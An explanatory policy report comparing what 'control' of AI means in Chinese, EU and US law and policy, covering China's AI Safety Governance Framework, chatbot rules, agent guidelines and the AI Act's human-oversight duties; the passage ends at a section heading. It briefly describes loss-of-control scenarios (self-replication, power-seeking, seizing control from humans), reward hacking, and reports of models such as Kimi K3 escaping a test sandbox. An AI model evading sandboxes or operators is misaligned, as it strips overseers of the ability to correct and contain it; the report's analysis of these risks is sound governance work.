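# How China, the European Union and the United States Understand Control of AI, and What That Means for Cooperation

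## What it means to control an AI system, and why governments use the word differently

It is official policy in China, the European Union and the United States that people must stay in control of artificial intelligence. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, one of the Communist Party's top decision-making bodies, to "ensure the safety, reliability, and controllability of AI", according to the English translation of the state news agency Xinhua's meeting summary, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive to the military and intelligence agencies, called for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

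These sentences are worded similarly, but the duties behind them differ. A Chinese company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public has to file the model with a regulator and test how it handles forbidden political topics. Under the AI Act, a European employer that sorts job applications with AI has to assign a competent person to monitor the system, with the power to overrule it. An American defence agency has to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that the vendor cannot switch the software off. Meeting one of these duties does not help meet the other two. This becomes a practical problem when China, the EU and the US try to agree on the risks of advanced AI, because they can use the same phrase without meaning any of the same things.

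### Four meanings of control

Technical control is the ability of a system's developers or operators to direct, correct and stop it. For example, an engineer has technical control if she can stop an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) when she notices it deleting the wrong files. *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), published by the international standards organisations ISO and IEC, gives the most careful definition. It calls a system controllable if the system can show its current state to a controller and can accept and carry out the controller's instructions, so that its state changes. A system that can no longer receive or execute feasible instructions is in an "out of control state". The causes listed include interrupted communication and limited resources, so a system can be out of control without resisting its controller.

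The American memorandum similarly defines "controllability" as the ability to watch what a system does and "take corrective action as needed". It uses a separate term, "steerability", for shaping the system's internal behaviour towards chosen objectives. Neither the memorandum's definition of controllability nor ISO/IEC's specifies who exercises control. ISO/IEC refers to a human or "another external agent", which could include a second piece of software.

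A recruiter exercises human oversight when she can read an AI's ranking of job applicants, question it and reject it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists what oversight involves under the AI Act, which includes watching for anomalies, resisting the habit of trusting the machine (automation bias), interpreting outputs, and being able to intervene, reverse or disregard them. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), which classifies the ways people take part in running AI systems, notes that someone who approves every output without checking it is "in the loop" but oversees nothing. An overseer in the Act's sense need not touch each decision, so long as she can step in. The same paper notes that it is difficult to set how good the supervision has to be, because there is no ground truth for "safe enough".

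ISO/IEC call controllability a technical prerequisite of human oversight, and the relation runs one way only: a stop button with nobody competent beside it is technical control without oversight. Nor can a competent person catch everything, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), the product of a seminar that brought together lawyers, psychologists and computer scientists, treats oversight as one safety layer among several. (The similar phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons and, as Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, note, has no universally accepted definition.)

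State control of AI services is a government's power to decide which services may operate and what they may say. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes a test in which a researcher asked Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu AI and DeepSeek named none and instead described the government's efforts to preserve it. The paper also describes the national standard behind such answers. Developers must guard against 31 kinds of risk, with violations of "core socialist values" listed first, and must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that they refresh every month. Some of the 31 risks would be familiar to a Western safety team. But state control of what a chatbot says is separate from technical control, because an engineer can stop the chatbot just as easily whichever answer it gives about the Uyghurs.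 The American memorandum, by contrast, bars national security agencies from developing or using AI to censor free speech.

Last, supply-chain control is a country's ability to build and run AI without depending on foreign chips, software or models. Xi asked for it in the same 2025 speech, when he called for mastering high-end microchips and foundational software. The United States wants a related kind of control. Under the memorandum, agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American forces rely on, or materially alter it without the government's knowledge and approval. The concern includes American vendors as well as foreign powers.

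A single document can contain several of these meanings. Within a few pages, the memorandum includes a technical definition, a supply-chain clause and a rule that commanders remain accountable. Xi's speech uses the same Chinese word with two meanings.

### The Chinese vocabulary

The Chinese word is *kekong* (可控), which means "controllable" and doesn't specify who does the controlling. It often appears in the formula "safe, reliable and controllable" (*anquan, kekao, kekong*). In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on Xi's speech, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of the AI safety organisation Concordia AI trace the formula back to the Politburo's first session on AI, in 2018. The State Council, China's cabinet, used it again in August 2025, this time as an aim of international cooperation, in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, a plan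 for spreading AI through the economy.

Adding *zizhu* (自主, "independent" or "self-reliant") to *kekong* ("controllable") changes the meaning. *Zizhu kekong* describes technology that foreigners cannot withhold or interfere with. This sense was part of Chinese policy well before the current concern about AI escaping its operators. According to Brookings' *China as a "Cyber Great Power"* (2021), Xi argued for adopting only foreign technology that is "controllable", while leaders at the industry ministry stressed that foreign networks tend not to be, which implied that China must build its own. By 2018, a related phrase, *anquan kekong* ("secure and controllable"), had reached product testing. The national standard *Controllability evaluation index for security of information technology products* (2018) has separate parts for rating general-purpose computers and office software, products that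 nobody fears will escape human control.

The Chinese term for loss of control is *shikong* (失控), a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, makes preventing it a principle. Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor whose commentary was reported by the state newspaper China Daily, explained the new principle as a way of keeping AI "safe, reliable and controllable" and guarding against runaway risks to human survival. At least in his reading, that older phrase can now cover the danger that worries many Western researchers.

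*Anquan* (安全) causes the most trouble because English has two words for it. According to a translator's note to the State Council plan, it covers both safety (protection from accidental harm) and security (protection from deliberate harm), and the translator chooses "safety", "security" or both at discretion. DigiChina, a translation project at Stanford University, used "secure" in the phrase "secure, reliable, and controllable" in 2018, and its editor has since described English versions of the term as "rarely perfect". In 2019 DigiChina published a translation of an "Artificial Intelligence Security White Paper" whose discussion of *anquan* begins with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which most English readers would consider a safety topic. German also has a single word, *Sicherheit*, but *Security, Sicherheit, ānquán* (2024), a linguistic comparison of the three languages, found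 that the concepts differ more than many people would expect.

In his 2025 speech, Xi called for a *zizhu kekong* system of basic AI software and hardware. Lingua Sinica explains this as essentially a call for independence from foreign suppliers, and the DigiChina editor reads the phrase the same way. Literal English translations can suggest a broader meaning. The Georgetown University translation of the Xinhua text has "autonomously controllable", China Daily has "independent, controllable", and Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* has "self-controlled". Out of context, a "self-controlled" AI system sounds like a machine that governs itself, which is close to the opposite of what people usually mean by human control. A hasty reader could therefore mistake a remark about chips for one about AI safety. Xi did discuss AI safety in a separate sentence about "safety, reliability, and controllability".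 Translating *anquan* as "security" in that sentence can narrow its meaning by leaving out accidents.

Analysts disagree about real cases on these grounds. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a pledge on *anquan*, which the English version translated as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, saw the pledge as a sign of surprising consensus with Western developers on safeguards against catastrophic risks. Alex Colville of the China Media Project objected that ten of the 17 had also contributed to the standard with the 31 risks, and concluded that the companies' idea of *anquan* puts political security first.

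The first half of that objection is well supported. *Chinese Assessments of AI*, by Arcesati and Creemers, also describes threats to the regime, including undesirable content, as a first priority of Chinese risk management, and technical standards as a way to keep such content out of chatbots. But the overlap of names shows only that these companies accept political control as part of *anquan*, which they could hardly refuse to do, and not that they are indifferent to an AI that escapes its operators. A company can use the word for both concerns, and the pledge alone does not show which of them its signatories had in mind.

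### Kinds of document, and what each can compel

Wording matters most in a binding law such as the EU's AI Act, because regulators can fine companies that break it, including foreign companies that sell into the EU. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models under the Act, and national authorities supervise most other systems.

China put off its plans for a comprehensive AI law and has relied heavily on administrative rules, which government agencies issue and enforce themselves. The main author of these rules is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the CAC began with online content and expanded into cybersecurity, data and algorithms. Its rules are compulsory, but lobbying can influence what they require. The CAC's April 2023 draft on generative AI required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and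 diversity" in all training data and outputs, which no developer could have achieved. Scholars and companies objected, and the July 2023 version was milder.

Technical standards then spell out how to comply. In China, most of this work is done by TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works closely with the CAC and turned the generative AI rules into detailed requirements. Standards, including ISO/IEC's, are usually voluntary on paper, but those for Chinese chatbots are effectively mandatory. A company must file its model with the CAC before launch, and the filing depends on meeting the regulator's standards.

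A voluntary code binds only those who sign it, and only for as long as they choose to comply. Examples include the Chinese companies' pledge and the self-regulation framework that Silicon Valley executives signed in September 2026 after President Donald Trump brought them together (Leong, 2026, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*).

An executive order is an instruction from the US president to the federal government. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for members of Congress to the order of June 2, 2026, lists tasks, each with a responsible body and a due date; several were due within 30 days. The order also lets the government vet the most advanced AI systems for up to a month before their release, but participation is voluntary for developers, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). The Center for AI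 Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests advanced models, cannot license or forbid them. In the United States, binding duties for developers of such models come mainly from states, particularly California and New York.

A US president can cancel a predecessor's orders on AI. Klare (2026) recalls in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that soon after taking office in January 2025, Trump told officials to end the previous administration's measures on advanced AI. Such directives have the most force where the government is the customer. Under the June 2026 memorandum, agencies must terminate contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, and waivers may last no longer than a year.

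On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. In official American usage, "super intelligence" now covers AI in general, while elsewhere it still means AI far beyond human ability, which makes mistranslation more likely.

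China, the EU and the United States all signed the Bletchley Declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, but no court or inspector can enforce it. It does record wording they could all accept, which has some value when they meet again. Still, a document's formal status is a poor guide to its practical force. A "recommended" Chinese standard can keep a product off the market, while an American president's order can leave developers free not to take part.

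These documents differ widely, but they can be compared on four questions. The first is whether the developer, the user or the state must keep control. The second is what they must control, which may be a model, a public chatbot or a supply of chips. The third is which danger control is meant to prevent, since "losing control" can refer to a malfunction, an AI that evades its operators, a forbidden opinion or a foreign embargo. The fourth is who checks that control is kept. ISO/IEC deliberately leave the first question open, and Xi's formula leaves nearly everything open. Under the American order of June 2026, the government does the checking if the developer agrees.

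## China: the AI Safety Governance Framework and the rules for AI services and agents

The AI Safety Governance Framework is the fullest official Chinese account of what could go wrong with AI. The standards committee TC260 has published a new version every September since 2024, under the guidance of the internet regulator, the CAC. The framework is not binding. The enforceable duties are in the CAC's rules for AI services, which deal mainly with what a chatbot may say, so they barely cover the risk of an AI escaping its operators' control, which is prominent in the framework.

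### The framework from 2024 to 2026

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) sorts dangers into inherent risks, which come from the technology itself, and application risks, which come from its use. Loss of control is the last item on the list, in a group of "ethical risks" that also includes discrimination and changing attitudes to work and childbearing. The framework describes it in a single sentence, as the risk that an AI might acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek external power and try "to seize control from humans".

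The framework pairs risks with technical countermeasures, but version 1.0 offers little against this risk. For ethical risks, it recommends checks against discrimination, plus emergency controls for AI in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive sectors. The governance chapter goes further and calls for registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach "a certain threshold", though it gives no number.

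Version 1.0 also lists threats to "ideological security", system failures after outside attacks, and foreign export restrictions that could cut off chips and software. It therefore covers state control of AI services, technical control and supply-chain control, under separate headings.

Version 2.0, from September 15, 2025, adds a new first step to the scenario. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes the passage, in which AI may first make sudden and unexpectedly large "leaps" in intelligence, and then acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. After a sudden leap, operators would have to rely on the controls they already had, whereas if AI improved gradually, they would probably see clumsy attempts at self-replication before successful ones and could add controls in time.

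Version 2.0 also added a fifth governance principle, trusted application and preventing loss of control. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called this a "major leap" in the logic of governance, because the core aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control.

A new annex, "Fundamental Principles for Trustworthy AI", puts human control first. It calls for a human control system at critical stages, so that "humans retain the final decision-making authority", according to Sheehan and Singer (2025) in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. As a countermeasure, the framework suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. It therefore includes both human oversight, through the final decision, and technical control, through the circuit breakers. The quoted principle doesn't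 specify which humans make the final decision. They could be the developer's engineers, the customer or a government official, who might want different things in an emergency.

Version 2.0 also uses "loss of control" to mean losing control of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Models learn some of this knowledge from their broad training data, and terrorists could extract it. But a model that helps a terrorist may be following instructions perfectly, which would make it fully controllable in the ISO/IEC sense. A Chinese official and a Western safety researcher could therefore both express concern about "loss of control" while one meant terrorists getting weapons knowledge and the other meant an AI system that doesn't follow instructions.

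Version 2.0 was also the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. It warned that criminals could use them to train "malicious models" and that their defects could spread to everything built on them. It proposed only stronger assessment in response, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. Open-weight models are a serious problem for a framework that relies on circuit breakers, because many of China's leading models are open-weight and a developer can switch off its own servers but not the copies on other people's computers.

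The remaining changes made the framework easier to apply. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes five risk levels, from low to "extremely serious". A system's level depends on where it is used, how intelligent it is and how widely people use it. Version 2.0 of the framework also added a category of "derivative" risks to society, such as lost jobs and pressure on electricity supplies, and reorganised its advice by stage, from research to daily operation.

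Version 3.0 replaced it on September 14, 2026. Xinhua's official announcement, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), says the new version keeps the same core logic and updates the risks and countermeasures. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) now describes one danger as present rather than future. It states that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development through recursive self-improvement, in which systems improve the methods that produce them. It calls for "attention and vigilance" (需要予以关注和警惕) over whether this will go beyond what people can predict and control. Version 3.0 keeps the fifth principle and the annex on trustworthy AI, and it adds an annex on managing the risks of AI agents, which takes up 14 pages of the English text. Its first priority, however, is still to promote AI innovation.

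The CAC calls the framework a "technical document" in its announcement of version 2.0, as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. The framework's influence comes from the standards TC260 develops from it. Four months after version 1.0, the committee published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer compare the framework to the voluntary risk guidance of the US standards agency NIST, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. The clearest example so far is the labelling standards, which have little to do with AI escaping human control.

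### What a chatbot provider has to do

The main binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 15, 2023. Seven agencies signed them, with the CAC first and the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, second. Signature order indicates influence in the Chinese bureaucracy. Carnegie Endowment researchers link the commission's rise to a view among leaders that economic recovery mattered more than ideological purity.

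The Measures cover anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. This exemption matters for loss of control because a laboratory could train a dangerous model and run it internally for months without having any obligations to the CAC under these rules.

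A provider must get its training data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and use personal information only with consent or on another legal basis. It must also take effective measures to make the data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse, a weaker requirement than the one in the draft. Most of this is ordinary data protection and quality control, which doesn't directly serve control in any of the four senses. But keeping forbidden political material out of the data does serve state control of AI services.

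The next step is a security assessment, which the Measures require for services with "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilisation". In practice, this category includes public chatbots. The provider tests its model against TC260's standard with the 31 risks. These tests can also expose technical faults, but the step mainly serves state control, because the requirement depends on whether a service can influence public opinion. A very capable or autonomous model that could not do so would not need to be assessed.

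The provider then files with the CAC, a step that works like a licence. In *Why we should cooperate with China on AI regulation* (2026), an interview by the Swedish think tank ISDP, the researcher Tom Abram says China's registration systems exist to "map, monitor, and retain control over" a large and fast-changing industry. Companies filed 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. Carnegie takes the faster pace as a sign that the authorities have become confident that they can control what the models produce.

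After launch, the provider is responsible, as the producer, for the content its model generates. That content must uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite subversion, damage national unity or promote terrorism. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating and spreading it, delete it, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities.

Under these rules, the state's control of AI depends on companies' technical control of their models. To comply, a company needs working tools to monitor, interrupt and retrain its model. The same tools would help against a model that had begun to deceive its operators. But a company that builds them to satisfy the CAC will use them to watch for forbidden words, and could therefore miss an AI agent copying itself to another server.

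Providers must also label AI-generated images and video, handle complaints, keep minors from becoming dependent on the service, and explain their data and algorithms to inspectors on request. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, officials can suspend the service. The CAC has sent specialised teams to audit companies, and these audits focus heavily on how the models answer politically sensitive questions.

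The Measures barely address human oversight in the European sense, and they address supply-chain control only by encouraging the use of secure and trustworthy chips, software and computing power.

Later rules also regulate one kind of service or content at a time. Since September 2025, providers have had to mark most AI-generated content with visible labels and hidden metadata. A regulation on AI companions bans virtual partners and virtual family members for minors, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. As in 2023, regulators removed draft requirements that companies would have found hard to meet at scale.

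### Agents, ethics and the unfinished AI law

Rules about content suit chatbots better than AI agents, which can do harm by deleting files or spending money. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued joint guidelines on agents. Under the guidelines, developers are to get better at discovering improper behaviour, intervening, blocking it and recovering from it, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. This is the clearest statement of technical control in any of the CAC's documents on AI services. The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities. Such a loss of control could happen without any leap in intelligence or self-awareness, for example if an agent kept placing orders after its owner had told it to stop.

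The guidelines also say that users should keep the final decision over what an agent decides autonomously. This is a form of human oversight, but unlike the AI Act, the guidelines do not require the overseer to be competent. The user may be anyone with a phone, since version 3.0 of the framework mentions "agent phones" among the products now reaching the general public. Someone who asks an agent to arrange a holiday can approve the final booking, but is unlikely to notice if the agent has also passed on their address book.

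Reuters writes that the guidelines "require" these things of developers, which may overstate their legal force. The Interim Measures are a departmental rule with penalties, whereas guidelines set out what regulators expect and usually become enforceable when a rule or mandatory standard repeats them. TC260 was already working toward standards on agent safety, having listed the subject among its priorities for 2026 and published a 90-page report on the risks of autonomous agents.

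Courts could also give the May guidelines force. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) summarises a Supreme People's Court opinion on liability for generative AI. Under the opinion, a software provider is liable for harm only if it was at fault. The official commentary adds that the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developers and providers owe relative to its users. The standard is stricter for AI with a physical body, such as a robot. The May guidelines are an obvious benchmark for deciding whether a provider was careful enough, although courts need not apply the opinion that way.

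TC260's ethics guidelines, published on May 19, 2026, have less force. They are, by their own description, a "principle-based and reference technical document", according to *China promotes human-centered AI governance* (Jiang and Shi, 2026). Under the guidelines, leadership over AI applications "belongs to humans", and people should keep the ability to judge, supervise, intervene and correct at key stages. This wording is close to the AI Act's terms for human oversight, but it does not impose a legal duty. The guidelines also advise users to treat AI as a tool and not to let it replace their friends.

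A general AI law could turn some of this advice into duties. The State Council announced in 2023 that it planned to draft one for the national legislature, but later put off the plan. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating its research into broader AI legislation. Legal experts have meanwhile written their own draft laws, according to an October 2026 issue of Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. Abram points out that China often regulates specific problems first and combines the rules later, as it has done with commercial space activities, which would make the absence of a general AI law normal practice rather than a sign of little interest.

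### Xi's speech, American models and export controls

On July 17, 2026, Xi Jinping made his first appearance at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and gave the keynote address, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). He said AI should "always remain under human control", which at least specifies who is in control, unlike the older formula "safe, reliable and controllable". Xi also asked the authorities to watch both the intrinsic and the derivative risks of AI, which are two of the three risk categories in version 2.0 of the framework. Either he had adopted a technical committee's terms, or he and the committee had taken them from the same advisers.

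Xi's speech creates no legal duty, though Chinese ministries take direction from what he says. How much weight it gets should also depend on the audience, since he was speaking to foreign leaders at a conference where, as DigiChina notes, Beijing was promoting its own model of global AI development.

Two months later, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, described a different danger. In an article published on September 13, he warned that advanced American models, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure. He called for stronger AI security in all areas. These models would be just as dangerous to Chinese power grids if they followed an American operator's orders exactly. The preface to version 3.0 of the framework, published the next day, also warns of automated, large-scale and more intelligent cyberattacks.

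On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreign customers could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing procedure. Concordia AI's newsletter said the controls were "not the end of open weight".

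The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, which would connect the controls to the framework's concern about dangerous knowledge. The form of the controls suggests another purpose as well. If foreigners can use a model but it stays on Chinese servers, Chinese companies and officials can cut them off. That gives China the kind of power over others that its supply-chain policy tries to deny the United States. In 2024, version 1.0 of the framework said that "certain countries" used export restrictions to disrupt the AI supply chain. The draft list was not yet final in early December 2026, but companies that export the listed technologies must already register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

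### Does "controllable" mainly mean political control?

Some analysts think the talk of control is mostly about the Communist Party. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, argues that governance that keeps advanced AI "safe, reliable, and controllable" also keeps it "shaped by Party priorities for internal security and political-military integration". Johnson makes the point in passing, in an article about industrial strategy, and does not examine the loss-of-control passages.

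Other sources offer better evidence for the criticism. Sheehan and Singer, who take the framework seriously, conclude that control over politically sensitive content has been "the core driver" of China's binding AI rules. Abram sees social stability and the Party's control of information as the first priority, ahead of individual rights. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on conversations around the Shanghai conference, found that regulators still focused primarily on content and information security. They focused much less on catastrophic misuse or on AI that moves beyond human control, a danger that version 1.0 of the framework had identified nearly two years earlier.

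However, the framework does not fit this reading well, because a government that wanted only obedient chatbots would have no reason to write about self-replication, recursive self-improvement or circuit breakers. Sheehan and Singer considered whether these passages were meant for foreigners and decided that the main audience was domestic, even though the first two versions came with official English translations and cited China's initiative on global AI governance. TC260 released version 2.0 at a national cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations General Assembly a week later, and the first version had already led to Chinese standards.

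Other bodies close to the CAC have gone further than the framework. One of them, the World Internet Conference, published a report that discusses "uncontrollable risks that could threaten human survival and development". According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the report proposes international emergency procedures for suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of models. These are only proposals, but they address risks beyond chatbots discussing politically sensitive subjects such as Tiananmen.

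The two concerns are also less separate than the criticism assumes. Sheehan and Singer describe the Party's fear that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". An authoritarian government may therefore have an especially strong motive to prevent loss of control, though for reasons a European lawyer would not share. But the same motive could lead it to define the danger badly. Officials might relax about a model that gives perfect political answers, even though those answers reveal little about what it would do with access to a bank account and a server.

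The criticism is therefore accurate about what China enforces, but it misses part of the official meaning of control. That meaning includes catastrophic risk, which has become a larger part of it with each version of the framework. However, a company that wants to sell a chatbot in China has to prove before launch that the chatbot is politically reliable, while the Interim Measures do not require it to prove that the model won't deceive its operators or copy itself.

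### How far Chinese developers test for catastrophic risks

The law requires little in this area, so much depends on what developers do voluntarily. The Asia Society found that China's leading laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority. Several people told its researchers that American chip restrictions make this worse by leaving laboratories less computing power for testing. That may be true, but people who want the restrictions lifted also have a reason to say it.

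Voluntary commitments have done little to change this. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies from several countries promised to assess and manage severe risks from their most advanced models. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reported that none of the Chinese signatories had kept these promises and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. Within China, DeepSeek signed the December 2024 pledge but was absent from a second round of commitments.

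DeepSeek also received a failing grade in the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. The other two companies that failed were xAI, which is American, and Mistral, which is French and came last. The highest grade went to Anthropic, another American company. The index therefore does not show that poor safety practice is a specifically Chinese problem, or that strict regulation at home makes companies safe.

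The most thorough Chinese testing for catastrophic risks has come from outside the big commercial developers. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory worked with Concordia AI on a framework for managing the risks of frontier models and published test results with it. Safety teams at Western laboratories would recognise almost all of this work. The evaluations cover seven dangers, including strategic deception, self-replication, uncontrolled AI research and collusion between AI systems. The framework sets "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" as early warnings.

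The laboratory also has a direct connection to the people who write Chinese standards through its director, Zhou Bowen, who chairs TC260's new working group on AI safety. At the group's first meeting, on March 31, 2026, he called for anticipating frontier risks and exploring how countries could recognise each other's test results, according to AI Safety in China. One of the vice-chairs comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, so the group is unlikely to neglect political content.

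Concordia AI also runs a monitoring platform. It started in 2025 by tracking models from 15 leading developers worldwide, including DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic, in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes the platform as the first in China to focus on catastrophic risks. Its report for early 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, Concordia AI announced that its risk indices had risen severalfold, as several models crossed a key threshold. These results cover both Chinese and foreign models. Independent testing exists in China, but an outside organisation can't make a developer delay a release.

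The state's capacity to test AI models is limited. China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, started in early 2025. A few months later, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that its main job was to represent China in international discussions, and that it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models independently. The government-affiliated research academy CAICT runs safety assessments, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes a programme that companies are invited to register for. Chinese standards also allow developers to commission outside assessments, but both kinds of assessment happen only if the company chooses.

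In the second half of 2026, some companies seemed to start doing more than the CAC asks of them. Concordia AI's newsletters from September and October report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had created a new safety department, that a model called GLM-5.3 came out in stages, and that Kimi, a model family from the company Moonshot, had new limits on help with cyberattacks. DeepSeek was working on reward hacking in agents, in which an AI finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. None of these steps is a published test for loss of control.

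In August 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had got around the restrictions of a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for testing, at the institute. The framework had been warning about this kind of behaviour since 2024. American models have evaded their controls too.

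## European Union: human oversight and loss of control under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, deals with control of AI in two places. Article 14 requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers, to protect the people being ranked or scored. Another chapter covers the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers must assess, among other dangers, whether people could lose the ability to direct a model or shut it down.

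The oversight duty depends on what people use a system for, so even a fairly simple CV-sorting program falls under it. An AI agent that escapes a laboratory's test environment usually doesn't, because it isn't being used for a purpose the duty covers, such as hiring or lending. The rules on loss of control depend on how powerful the model is, regardless of how customers use it. Both sets of rules can apply to one product, such as recruitment software built on a frontier model. The Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

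### What an overseer must be able to do

A system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices, and an AI system that works as a safety component in a product covered by these laws can be high-risk. The Act divides the duties between the "provider", which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the "deployer", which uses it.

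The provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text of the provision, lists what the system must enable an overseer to do. She must be able to understand its capacities and limits well enough to spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias. She must also be free to disregard, override or reverse any output, or not to use the system at all. Finally, she must be able to halt the system "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or similar procedure. The safe-state condition hardly matters for a CV-sorting program, but cutting the power to an AI that controls a patient's infusion pump could do more harm than leaving it on.

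Of these abilities, only the last is technical control in the ISO/IEC sense. The others depend on a person's judgement. The legal wording is also fairly soft, since the provider must enable the overseer to do these things "as appropriate and proportionate", and Article 14 does not specify what share of errors the overseer must catch. The article addresses risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from ordinary use or foreseeable misuse, and does not mention a system that resists its operators.

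A provider can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Authority may be the hardest of these to provide. A recruiter whose manager questions her every time she overrules the software will probably overrule it less often.

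A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. One of them may be the person operating the system, according to the Act's recital 73, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, so the rule may require only one additional person. EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Police and border guards are among the most likely users of such systems, and a false match could lead to someone being wrongly detained.

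### An example: ranking job applicants

Suppose a retailer receives 400 applications for a job and buys software to rank them. The software company, as the provider, might comply with Article 14 by showing the retailer's recruiter which parts of a CV raised or lowered an applicant's rank, letting her reorder the list, and warning in the instructions that it tested the product only on CVs in German and French. The retailer, as the deployer, has to choose a recruiter who can judge applications herself, train her on the product, and let her reject its ranking.

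The recruiter then notices that applicants who took several years off to raise children are all near the bottom. She can move them up or go back to reading applications by hand. If the retailer has reason to think that the system endangers people's rights, it must also tell the provider and suspend its use.

But she can only notice the pattern if she looks at the bottom of the list. Reading all 400 applications at five minutes each would take more than 33 hours, and the retailer bought the software to avoid that work. If she reads only the top 20, she might never see an application from a parent with a career break. Article 14 requires oversight "commensurate with the risks", but it doesn't specify how many applications she has to open. A careful deployer could have her read a random sample from the whole list every week, but one that carelessly had her approve the top 20 would still nominally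 have a trained, competent overseer.

### When the duties start

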